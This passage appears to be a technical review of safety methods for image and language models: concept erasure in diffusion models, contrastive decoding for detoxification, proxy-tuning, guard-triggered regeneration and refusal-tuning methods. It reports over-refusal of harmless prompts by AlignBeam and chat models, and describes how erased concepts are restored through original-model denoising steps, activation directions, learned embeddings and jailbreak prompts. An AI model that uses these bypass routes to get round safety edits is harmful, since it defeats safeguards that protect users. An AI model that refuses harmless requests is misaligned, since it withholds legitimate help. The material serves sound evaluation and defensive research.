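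Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps. The target is the reversed-sign form of negative prompting, anchored at the unconditional prediction. If η were 0, the target would be the unconditional prediction, and the word "nudity" would have the same effect as an empty prompt. A positive η moves the target past the unconditional prediction.

The previous section's worked example had 1.0 unit of nudity in the prediction for the unwanted content and 0.7 in the unconditional prediction. If the edited model matches its target perfectly, the prompt "nudity" gives these results:

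| Model | Prediction for "nudity" | Output at a guidance scale of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 2.95 |
| Edited, η = 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Edited, η = 1 | 0.4 | −1.55 |
| Edited, η = 3 | −0.2 | −6.05 |

The last column applies if training leaves the unconditional prediction at 0.7. In that case, an edit with η = 1 makes ordinary guidance steer away from nudity exactly as strongly as it steered towards it before the edit.

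Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a broader aim, which is to make a picture x less likely the more it looks like c:

new probability of x ∝ P(x) ÷ P(c | x)^η

P(x) is the original model's probability for the picture, and P(c | x) is the probability that the picture shows c. A model that achieved this would rarely produce nudity from any prompt. But the training directly corrects only the prediction for the concept's name. Predictions for other prompts, including the empty one, change only because they use some of the same weights. The edit can therefore change how the model responds to the name while leaving it able to draw the concept.

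How far the edit spreads depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. ESD-u changes all the other layers, which don't read the prompt directly. In Gandikota and colleagues' examples, erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x had little effect on other artists' styles, while ESD-u changed those too. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it.

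ESD-u worked well on ordinary unsafe prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 796 pictures with exposed body parts from the I2P prompts, and the edited model made 134. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for token-based image models.

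ESD sometimes removed only the most distinctive part of a concept. When Gandikota and colleagues erased "church", the crosses disappeared from the pictures but the buildings remained. A classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures, compared with 73.8% before the erasure.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent the erasure even if they had the weights. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), a later study that included two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, found otherwise. It distinguishes between a model that avoids a concept and one that has lost it. In guidance-based avoidance, the concept's name steers the model away from it, but the model can still draw the concept if something else prompts it to. In destruction-based removal, the model is unlikely to draw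 the concept whatever the input. The name may still steer the model towards the concept, but it ends up drawing something similar instead.

To tell these apart, Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten kinds of object, including churches and parachutes, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Besides ESD-x and ESD-u, the methods were:

- UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without gradual training;
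- RECE, which repeats such calculations to remove inputs that still bring the concept back;
- STEREO, which searches for prompts that still work and then trains against them;
- gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, making the model worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept;
- task vectors, which subtract one set of weights from another.

The most revealing test used the original model for the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model for the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, and its accuracy on concepts the researchers had not erased. According to the paper's appendix, these percentages cover objects but not styles.

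| Method | Ordinary prompt | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

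The unedited model scored 78.0%. With ordinary prompts, all seven methods seem to have worked, and UCE and ESD-x produced the object only about 4% of the time. But when the unedited model ran the first fifth of the steps, ESD-x produced the object 70% as often as the unedited model did, and UCE 80% as often.

The ESD formula suggests why. The original model can probably finish a half-drawn church without a prompt, so its predictions for "church" and for the empty prompt should be close. The difference in the training target is then small, leaving mostly the anchor, which completes the church. This is the same guidance collapse, now inside the training target. This explanation is only an inference, because Lu and colleagues did not measure the two predictions.

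The original model supplied part of the church, so the test does not show that ESD-x would draw one from scratch. Lu and colleagues also trained ESD for only 200 steps, compared with Gandikota and colleagues' 1,000, and doubled the learning rate, which may have made ESD look weaker. But every method got the same kind of help from the original model, and the object still appeared in only 3.2% of pictures for gradient ascent. The ranking was similar when the researchers searched for inputs that would bring the concept back, with the object appearing in 71.2% of pictures for UCE, 65.9% for ESD-x and 0.6% for gradient ascent.

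The methods that held up best did the most damage to unrelated concepts, on which accuracy was 52.2% for gradient ascent and 75.0% for UCE. But general damage can't fully explain the low completion rate, because gradient ascent kept about two-thirds of the original model's accuracy on unrelated concepts and only 4% of its accuracy on the erased ones.

Lu and colleagues also examined what the models produced in place of the erased concept. As the edit was strengthened, models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one consistent substitute. Models edited with ESD produced varied images resembling those the model makes without a prompt, and stronger edits changed them little. This fits how *EraseFlow* (2025) describes ESD's training, which encourages the model to act like the unconditional model while avoiding c. Anything in the baseline, including any nudity, may therefore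 appear in place of the erased concept.

The two categories overlap in places. STEREO resisted nearly every search for an input that would bring back the erased concept, but its completion rate rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model drew ten steps instead of five. A model edited with task vectors could still recognisably fill in the missing middle of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) includes an empty prompt in a related test that starts from an existing picture, which could help separate what the baseline restores from what the prompt does.

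In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models after concept erasure using a technique close to activation steering. They computed a direction from the original model's activations and added it to those of the edited model. Across five erasure methods, nudity returned in 48–77% of the test pictures, compared with 0–6% for a matched random direction. Results for artistic styles varied, with Seurat's often returning and Monet's never.

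These figures are somewhat generous, because Shi and colleagues reported the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene for each model and concept. They also caution that the direction carries information from the original model, so the edited model may be building the concept from that information rather than from anything it kept. The same doubt applies when the edited model completes a picture that another model began.

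### Safety whatever the prompt

The task-vector method subtracts weights instead of predictions. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first train a copy of the model to produce *more* of the unwanted concept. They then subtract the change in weights:

new weights = original weights − α × (weights of the copy − original weights)

The change in weights is the task vector, and α is the strength of the edit. The formula contains no prompt, which Pham and colleagues argue makes the edit less dependent on particular words than ESD is.

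They call their goal "unconditional safety", meaning safety whatever the input, not safety when the prompt is empty. A model that produces only landscapes from an empty prompt still fails if a single other prompt reliably produces nudity.

They look for the simplest prompt that produces the unwanted content with a probability above some limit. The more complex that prompt has to be, the safer the model. Checking every prompt is impossible for Stable Diffusion, so they built a small model that draws handwritten digits and takes eight numbers as its prompt. They erased the digit 0, then tried every prompt in which each number takes one of L evenly spaced values. That makes L⁸ prompts, or 390,625 when L is 5.

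They also fine-tuned another copy of the model to draw other digits when asked for a 0. At L = 5, they found prompts that made this copy draw a 0 with very high probability. The probability stayed much lower for the model edited with a task vector, at every resolution they tried. This supports the idea that subtracting weights affects more than prompts that name the concept, but eight numbers are a tiny prompt space compared with ordinary language.

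Although "unconditional" has a different meaning here, the method does act on the baseline prediction. For Stable Diffusion, Pham and colleagues train the copy on pictures of the concept with an empty caption, so the copy learns to draw the concept without a prompt. Subtracting the change this training produces should make the concept rarer in the unconditional prediction. This may be one reason task vectors did so well when Lu and colleagues gave edited models half-finished pictures to complete.

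Raising α blocks more of the inputs that produce the concept but also harms unrelated pictures. At a low α, the concept's name may no longer produce it while other inputs still do. Pham and colleagues choose α by testing it against 100 varied inputs that produce the concept in the original model. Leaving some layers unedited also helps preserve other content.

### A negative prompt for a word the model has unlearned

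Suppose a developer adds Safe Latent Diffusion to an ESD model. In the worked example's original model, the safeguard's direction, ε(n) − ε(∅), contains 0.3 units of nudity. If erasure has made the model treat "nudity" like an empty prompt, the direction is zero and the safeguard has no effect.

An edit with η = 1 is worse. The prediction for "nudity" falls to 0.4 and the direction becomes −0.3, so subtracting it adds nudity. A jailbreak prompt that still holds 1.0 unit would give 2.95 units under ordinary guidance, and 2.95 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 5.2 units with the safeguard at full weight. Erasing the word more strongly could therefore make the negative prompt add more nudity to pictures that escape the erasure.

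Experiments by Shin and colleagues show that the clash occurs, though they don't test this calculation directly. The researchers used DUO, an erasure method that trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, not on the concept's name. Its setting β controls how closely the edited model has to stay to the original, so a low β allows a stronger edit. They added Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) or SAFREE to four versions of DUO, and tested each combination with the usual written negative prompts and then with a learned replacement.

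The nudity test used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts, and the violence test used 150 prompts from I2P. The table shows the defence rate, the share of prompts whose pictures a detector classified as safe.

| Content and β | DUO alone | + SLD, words | + SAFREE, words | + SLD, learned | + SAFREE, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Nudity, 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
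| Nudity, 1000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| Nudity, 2000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Violence, 250 | 60.7% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Violence, 500 | 75.3% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| Violence, 1000 | 61.3% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| Violence, 2000 | 18.7% | 58.0% | 57.3% | 76.0% | 83.3% |

Adding SAFREE with written prompts at β = 500 let eight more of the 95 nudity attacks succeed. At β = 1000, Safe Latent Diffusion made no difference. Shin and colleagues explain that the erased model has been trained to ignore the explicit words, but other inputs can still produce the content.

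A vanishing or reversed difference between noise predictions could account for the results with Safe Latent Diffusion, but not for those with SAFREE, which doesn't compare noise predictions. Perhaps the attacks that still work after erasure are mostly those that don't resemble the explicit words, which would leave SAFREE with little to filter.

Guidance did help in several cases, most of all with the lightly edited violence model, where Safe Latent Diffusion raised the defence rate from 18.7% to 58.0%. Shin and colleagues still call the gains for violence marginal, because they also consider how similar the pictures remain to the original model's. The combination scored 0.832 for similarity, where 1 means identical. A stronger edit without guidance, DUO at β = 1000, did about as well, with a defence rate of 61.3% and a similarity of 0.820.

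But the improvement at β = 1000 was more than "marginal". Adding Safe Latent Diffusion at that setting gave a defence rate of 76.0% and a similarity of 0.784. Erasure alone reached about the same rate at β = 500, but similarity fell to 0.632. For violence, at least, a developer may be better off combining a moderate edit with guidance than strengthening the edit.

### Giving guidance something to subtract

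The last two columns of the table show the repair Shin and colleagues propose. They replace the written negative prompt with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model accepts in place of a word. An automated search finds an embedding that makes the erased model produce the unwanted content again, and the safeguard then subtracts the prediction for that embedding.

In the worked example, an embedding whose prediction held 1.0 unit of nudity would restore the safety direction to 0.3 units. The result for the jailbreak prompt would then fall from 5.2 units to 0.7, the level of the baseline. The repair therefore gives guidance a proper reference again but does not remove the nudity in the baseline.

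It raised the defence rate in all eight rows, and the rate for nudity was never below 93.7%. Searching for the embedding took about 15 minutes per model. An embedding from the nudity model with β = 500 also worked on the other three, with defence rates of 90.5–100%, so a developer may not need a new one for every version.

The repair has drawbacks. It requires a collection of harmful pictures, and it moves the output further from the original model's. For nudity at β = 1000, similarity fell from 0.744 to 0.630 with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 0.666 to 0.591 with SAFREE. The embedding is also a working prompt for the erased content, so a developer who distributes it with the model gives users a way to bypass the erasure.

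The existence of such an embedding is evidence of avoidance in the sense used by Lu and colleagues. If DUO had destroyed the model's ability to draw nudity, the search should have failed, and a negative prompt would have had little to suppress.

### Mixing in the original model, or holding the baseline still

Two other methods deal with the baseline explicitly. One, *UnGuide* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025), keeps the original model and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to it. The training target has the same form as ESD's, but for nudity its anchor is the prediction for "a person wearing clothes" instead of the unconditional prediction, so nudity in the baseline does not enter the target. If the clothed-person prediction contains no nudity, the target at strength 1 is 0 − (1.0 − 0) = −1.0, compared with 0.4 for ESD.

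During generation, the software mixes the two models' predictions after applying ordinary guidance to each:

output = w × original + (1 − w) × adapted

For prompts that seem to ask for the erased concept, w is −1, which makes the output 2 × adapted − original. The adapted model is the anchor and the original is the reference. For other prompts, w is either 1, which gives the original model's output, or 2, which moves the mixture away from the adapted model.

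To choose w, the software measures how much the adapter changes the noise prediction for the user's prompt and for an empty prompt, averaging each over several half-finished pictures. If the change is larger for the user's prompt, the software treats that prompt as unsafe.

This worked well in tests. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected exposed body parts 31 times, compared with 123 for ESD-u and 743 for the original model. When Polowczyk and colleagues erased one of ten everyday classes, such as dogs or trucks, recognition averaged 6.5% for the erased class and 98.7% for the other nine. With ESD-u, the averages were 18.3% and 86.8%.

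The weak point is the decision about which prompts are unsafe. Suppose a prompt would give 2.95 units of nudity with the original model and 0.5 with the adapted one. At w = −1, the mixture gives 2 × 0.5 − 2.95 = −1.95. If the software fails to identify the prompt as unsafe and sets w to 1, the user gets the original model's full 2.95. At w = 2, the result would be 5.4. The tests covered objects, nudity and styles, but not jailbreak prompts designed to stay below the detection threshold.

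An unsafe baseline could make such misses more likely. The nudity adapter changes layers that also process the empty prompt, so if the unconditional prediction contains nudity, the adapter may change it a lot. That would raise the threshold, so a dangerous prompt would have to stand out more to trigger the correction. Each guided prediction that Polowczyk and colleagues mix already includes an unconditional prediction, so their statement that the mixing rule avoids unconditional predictions is true only of the outer formula.

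In 2024, Hong, Lee and Woo, in *All but One*, took a different approach, trying to keep the unconditional prediction as it was. They noted that training on a concept's name can also shift the unconditional prediction, and that guidance would carry this shift into pictures of everything else. Their training therefore has two parts. One changes the difference between the concept's prediction and the unconditional one, so that the name leads to a chosen replacement. The other adds a penalty,

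λ × ‖ε(∅) − ε₀(∅)‖²

which grows as the edited model's unconditional prediction moves away from the original's. The setting λ determines how strictly the baseline has to stay in place.

The penalty preserved ordinary pictures much better than ESD did. On structural similarity to the original model's pictures, where 1 means identical, the method scored 0.762 and ESD 0.231. But it removed less nudity, lowering the NudeNet score from 0.69 to 0.33, while ESD lowered it to 0.04.

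When Hong and colleagues set λ to 0, the edit became stronger and spread further. They could then add noise to an existing nude photograph, have the edited model remove the noise, and get a picture without the nudity. This worked even with an empty prompt, which suggests that the erasure had changed the unconditional prediction once it was no longer constrained. They showed example pictures but gave no success rate. If the effect is general, a developer who preserves the unconditional prediction to protect harmless pictures also preserves any nudity it contains.

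The two methods also offer different protection once the weights are public. Hong and colleagues' edit is part of the model people download, but a user of UnGuide can remove the adapter and run the original model.

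## What harmful text survives when one language model's scores are subtracted from another's?

In an image model, one network usually makes all the predictions that guidance combines, so it is hard to tell which prediction is responsible for unwanted content. It is easier to tell in DExperts because the anchor, the base model, is separate from the expert and anti-expert. As in the earlier three-token example, DExperts applies no correction to toxic wording when the expert and anti-expert assign it the same probability.

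### How much toxicity DExperts removed

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from the web. GPT-2 Large continued each opening 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The table shows how often an opening had at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. It also gives the perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicted the text and is usually lower for fluent writing.

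| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| DExperts without a separate expert | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Even after tuning on non-toxic comments, the expert on its own was nearly as toxic as GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the subtraction. The expert is useful mainly because it has the same online-comment style as the anti-expert, which the subtraction then cancels. When the base model replaced the expert, the formula subtracted the style along with the toxicity, which probably explains why perplexity rose to 52.0.

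The 12.8% rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 0.5% of single continuations would be toxic, compared with 2.9% for plain GPT-2. The experiment doesn't show why some toxicity remained. The expert and anti-expert may have given the toxic words similar scores, or the correction may have been too weak.

Another experiment came closer to isolating the base model's influence. Liu and colleagues tuned an expert on positive film reviews and an anti-expert on negative ones, then collected 2,500 prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively all 25 times. DExperts produced positive continuations 36.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the positive expert alone, so the base model's scores seem to have made the output less positive, even with an anti-expert to counter them. On prompts that GPT-2 continued positively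 about half the time, DExperts did better than the expert alone, with 94.5% against 79.8%.

Part of the reason may be that DExperts chooses only from the base model's shortlist, here the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The shortlist seems to have mattered less for toxicity. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 Ada revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but DExperts still lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

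### Does it miss implicit hate?

Because the anti-expert models overt toxicity, DExperts might miss politely worded prejudice. Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026) tested this with GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. On ordinary web prompts, Perspective API rated 95.8% of plain GPT-2's continuations safe and 100% of those from DExperts. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice against minority groups without slurs, 98.5% of the DExperts continuations were safe.

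Surana and colleagues call this a "robustness gap" and attribute it to an anti-expert trained on too little implicit hate. The explanation fits the formula, but a gap of 1.5 percentage points is weak evidence for it. They didn't run plain GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts, so we can't tell how much toxic text DExperts removed there. It removed nearly all of it if GPT-2 alone would have produced 20% toxic text, but none if GPT-2 would also have produced 1.5%.

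The two tests also differed in length. The ToxiGen continuations could run to 30 tokens instead of 20, giving them more room to turn toxic. The paper also does not give the number of prompts, which matters because failures are so rare. At the 0.5% rate estimated above, a run of 200 continuations would contain no toxic ones more than a third of the time, so a score of 100% does not necessarily mean that DExperts had eliminated toxic output.

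Perspective API is poor at recognising implicit hate, so the true failure rate could be well above 1.5%. But it could also be lower, because such classifiers overrate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions minorities, as Liu and colleagues point out, and every ToxiGen prompt is about a minority group. The replication also lowered the scale from 2 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty that the settings for plain GPT-2 don't include. It confirms that DExperts reduces overt toxicity in a very small model, but doesn't settle the question about implicit hate.

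A better design would test on kinds of hate speech left out of the anti-expert's training. *Detoxification for LLM* does this by training its toxic model on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and adding hate speech about disability to the tests.

The paper also argues that controls applied while a model generates text cannot completely suppress the toxicity it has learned. It proposes using the contrast between a normal and a toxic model to rewrite toxic training text, then training other models on the result. For GPT-2 XL, this lowered the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 42% to 18%. Although this approach changes the anchor itself, the basic limitation remains, because the rewriting step targets tokens that the toxic model scores higher than the normal one does. Prejudice that both models express equally can therefore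 pass into the new training text.

### Harm that only the large model has

Proxy-tuning, mentioned earlier, uses the DExperts formula to give a large model the effects of chat training without training it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, some of whom had worked on DExperts, compute

output logits = z(large) + [z(small, tuned) − z(small, untuned)]

The same sum in a different order is

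output logits = z(small, tuned) + [z(large) − z(small, untuned)]

The second form describes the small tuned model plus whatever the large model has and the small untuned one lacks. This is how the output gains the large model's extra knowledge, and any harmful behaviour that only the large model has would arrive in the same way. In the trait formula, with a scale of 1, there are three cases:

| Unwanted behaviour | Large | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Output |
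|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong in both untuned models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stronger in the large model | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only in the large model | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row may be too pessimistic. Chat training teaches a general habit of refusing, and a small model can refuse a request it couldn't have carried out. Its preference for "I cannot" then carries over to the large model. The risk is greater when the small model doesn't recognise the request as harmful, for example because the request is in a language only the large model understands.

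Liu and colleagues measured safety with prompts that list hateful statements and ask the model to add another. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as the small pair. Proxy-tuning lowered the share of toxic responses from 70.4% to 0.1% for the 13-billion-parameter base model and from 67.4% to 0.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Direct chat training gave 0.0% at both sizes. But an untuned 7-billion-parameter model can presumably continue a list of hateful statements too, so these results belong in the first row of the table.

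On arithmetic word problems, proxy-tuning achieved 77% of the improvement from direct tuning for the 13-billion-parameter model, but only 53% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The difference between two small models apparently reproduces less of tuning's effect when the large model is much bigger. Arithmetic is a wanted skill, though, and safety may not follow the same pattern.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) later compared proxy-tuning with their own method. The large model was Qwen2.5-7B without chat training, and the tuned model had either 7 billion or 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows the share of responses to harmful prompts that a judge model classified as not harmful.

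| Prompt set | No control | 7B tuned model | 0.5B tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 79.4% | 97.5% | 91.0% |
| HarmBench, standard | 47.3% | 88.6% | 62.3% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 40.3% | 87.1% | 53.2% |
| Sorry-Bench | 30.5% | 70.2% | 50.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 20.1% | 31.5% | 22.0% |

The smaller tuned model helped much less, especially with the contextual prompts, which put the request in the language of a particular field. This may be because a model with only 0.5 billion parameters overlooks harm that a larger one can produce, or because it is worse at refusing in general. Chawla and colleagues also list a weight of 0.5 and only six controlled tokens for this comparison, so they may have used a weaker form of proxy-tuning than the original.

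Neither set of tests isolates harmful behaviour found only in the large model. A direct test would be to train such behaviour into the large model alone and then check whether the small pair removes it.

### Subtracting the fluency too

The costs of subtraction can be severe when the formula doesn't protect the anchor. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, ran a pilot study in which the expert was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. The amateur was an "uncensored" version of the same model with a system prompt designed to produce harmful answers. Their rule was

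output logits = z(expert) − α × z(amateur)

Raising α from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but it also lowered the quality of responses that had needed no correction. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred these to its own responses in 64.5% of comparisons when α was 0 and in almost none when α was 1.

The formula goes a long way towards explaining the collapse. In the standard contrastive formula, (1 + β) × z(expert) − β × z(amateur), the two weights always add up to 1. In the pilot they add up to 1 − α, which is clearer when the rule is written as

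output logits = (1 − α) × z(expert) + α × [z(expert) − z(amateur)]

Raising α therefore strengthens the difference and shrinks the anchor, until only the difference remains at α = 1. Suppose both models give a sensible next word a logit of 10 and a nonsensical one a logit of 0. The sensible word is about 22,000 times as likely as the nonsensical one at α = 0, about 150 times as likely at α = 0.5, and equally likely at α = 1. The standard formula would keep the ratio at about 22,000 for any β.

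The pilot is good evidence that text becomes incoherent when a control subtracts what both models know about language, but it isn't evidence that this happens when the anchor's scores are kept in full. DExperts kept them in full and, with a scale of 2, raised perplexity only from 25.5 to 32.4.

The pilot also does not measure how much harm the two models share. At α = 1, shared harm cancels along with shared fluency, so the remaining 6.55% must come from something else, such as mistakes by the model that classified the responses. The fall from 12.28% is hard to interpret because some answers may have become harmless only because they no longer said anything useful.

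### Subtracting only after an alarm

Hu and colleagues conclude that a control should leave harmless text alone. Their software holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, checks the response after every 20 new tokens. If the guard model raises an alarm, the software deletes the held-back tokens and generates them again in a safer way, up to five times. They compared several ways of doing this:

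| Method | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction throughout, no alarm | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| After an alarm: ordinary generation | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| After an alarm: subtraction | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| After the first alarm: subtraction to the end | 3.54% | 45.41 |
| After an alarm: self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 |

All the subtractions in the table used α = 1. Limiting them to flagged passages preserved most of the quality and also made the responses safer. Flagging alone helped little, since regenerating the flagged text without subtraction left 10.06% of responses harmful.

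The last method, which Hu and colleagues call introspection, uses no subtraction. The model writes a short criticism of its own answer, beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and continues from there. This was as safe as subtraction and gave better answers, so once a detector is in place, subtracting another model's scores may not be worth the trouble. Holding back more text reduced harmful responses further, to about 1% when users waited for 120 tokens on average.

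With an alarm, safety depends on what the guard model can detect as well as what the amateur model contains. Harm that the guard model fails to detect never triggers a correction. Hu and colleagues also used a guard model to count the harmful responses, so their percentages could leave out the same kinds of harm.

### Adding an aligned model instead

AlignBeam, the method that Chawla and colleagues propose, subtracts nothing. It mixes the next-token probabilities of a risky model with those of a small aligned model, meaning one that its developers have trained to refuse harmful requests:

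mixed score = α × P(aligned) + (1 − α) × P(risky)

The usual α is 0.5. The software calculates this score only for the aligned model's 50 most likely tokens, then rescales the results to sum to 1. DExperts takes its shortlist from the base model, whereas AlignBeam takes it from the aligned model. A refusal is therefore available even if the risky model gives it a very low probability, and a harmful opening is excluded if it falls outside the aligned model's top 50.

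The three highest-scoring tokens each start a candidate response. The software mixes the two models' predictions for the first six tokens of each candidate, and the risky model generates the rest alone. A judge model then picks the safest candidate. Ordinary proxy-tuning requires the two models to share a vocabulary, but this method doesn't because the software translates tokens into text and back.

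To find out how much the aligned model contributes, Chawla and colleagues replaced it with a version of the same size that had not had this training. The risky model was Llama-3.1-8B without chat training. These are the shares of responses that contained a stock refusal phrase:

| Prompt set | Llama alone | With unaligned model | With aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5% | 69.4% | 94.4% |
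| HarmBench, standard | 15.0% | 52.1% | 79.6% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 8.1% | 38.7% | 79.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9% | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless prompts) | 11.0% | 25.4% | 22.3% |

Alignment training added 25 to 40 percentage points on the harmful prompts, but mixing in an unaligned model also helped a great deal. Chawla and colleagues credit the latter improvement to the choice between candidates, which is doubtful because refusals on AdvBench rose slightly, to 97.9%, when they removed the judge from the full method.

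The "unaligned" model may already have tended to refuse, since another Qwen model without chat training, Qwen3-8B-Base, refused 91.9% of the AdvBench prompts by itself. If so, the ablation underestimates how much AlignBeam depends on the model it mixes in.

AlignBeam's advantage over the two subtraction methods, proxy-tuning and contrastive decoding, was largest when the helper model was weak. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with a 0.5-billion-parameter helper, 79.0% of responses to contextual prompts were not harmful with AlignBeam, compared with 53.2% with proxy-tuning and 38.7% with contrastive decoding, which was no better than using no control. With a 7-billion-parameter helper, AlignBeam and proxy-tuning tied at 87.1% and contrastive decoding reached 90.3%. With only 62 contextual prompts, small differences mean little.

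The risky model begins to write alone after the sixth token, and its harmful behaviour can still return then. On WildJailbreak, whose attacks spread the harmful request over several sentences, AlignBeam raised Llama's refusal rate only from 13.3% to 19.7%. A mathematics model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, sometimes opened with a refusal and then answered the harmful question. Mixing for 20 tokens made this rarer but did not stop it.

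AlignBeam also inherits the aligned model's faults. Refusals of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard doubled, and in separate tests they stayed near 20% over a wide range of α.

### When the refusal is the unwanted behaviour

Chat models often refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Reducing these refusals requires the opposite correction from the one that blocks harmful answers. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one fixed correction could serve both aims. They ran each model twice, once normally and once with the paper's title as its system prompt, and used the difference between the two runs to find the tokens that drive refusal. Adding this difference makes a refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes one less likely.

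The table gives average refusal rates for versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen3 with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Correction | Harmless questions refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add | 48.04% | 99.85% |
| Always subtract | 14.83% | 97.48% |
| Switch between the two | 19.16% | 99.55% |

Constant subtraction halved the refusals of harmless questions but let through about five times as many malicious requests as no correction did. SelfCD, an earlier method of this kind, did more damage, lowering Llama 3's refusals of malicious requests from 99.28% to 91.51%.

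The last row shows AdaCD, the method Qi and colleagues recommend. For the first few tokens of a response, the software checks whether the same token is most probable in both the normal run and the refusing run, and whether its probability in the normal run is nearly as high as in the refusing run. If both are true, the software adds the difference; otherwise it subtracts it. This kept refusals of malicious requests at the original level and removed about a third of unnecessary refusals.

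The rule works only if the model's ordinary prediction is already safe. When a jailbreak prompt gets the model to comply, that prediction differs from the refusing run's, much as it would for a harmless question. The software then subtracts the refusal and makes a harmful answer more likely. The tests contained few such cases, because the three models refused 99.5% of the malicious requests without any correction.

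## Does the subtraction itself reduce false descriptions of images?

Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes describe objects that aren't there, an error known as object hallucination. One suspected cause is habit. A model that has seen many pictures of dining tables with forks may mention a fork whenever it sees a dining table. To counter this, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, ran the model on the real picture and on a copy with random noise added. Visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, then uses the noisy copy as the reference:

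score = z(real) + α × [z(real) − z(noisy)]

The method assumes that adding noise to an image hides the visual evidence but leaves the model's habit unchanged, or even strengthens it. Leng and colleagues illustrated this with a picture of a black banana. As they added noise, the model became less likely to call the banana black and more likely to call it yellow or green.

*MAD* (2026) states the assumption that true words score much higher with the real picture than with the degraded one, while false words score about the same with both. If this holds, the subtraction leaves a false word's score at the anchor's level, and the false word ranks below the true word only because the true word's score rises. The minimum condition, according to *CONCOR*, is that noise lowers the true word's score more than the false word's.

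This condition is easy to check for yes/no questions. Let m be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The subtraction can correct a false "yes" only if m is higher for the noisy picture than for the real one. Suppose m is 1 for the real picture, so the model wrongly answers "yes", and α is 1. If m is 3 for the noisy picture, the adjusted score is 1 + (1 − 3) = −1, and the answer changes to "no". If m is −2 for the noisy picture, the adjusted score is 1 + (1 + 2) = 4, and the model favours the wrong "yes" more strongly.

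### A push towards "yes"

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on POPE, a set of 27,000 questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions name an object in the picture, and the rest name an absent object that is random, common, or "adversarial", meaning it often appears alongside things in the picture. VCD raised accuracy throughout. For example, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on random objects in pictures from the COCO collection rose from 83.3% to 87.7%.

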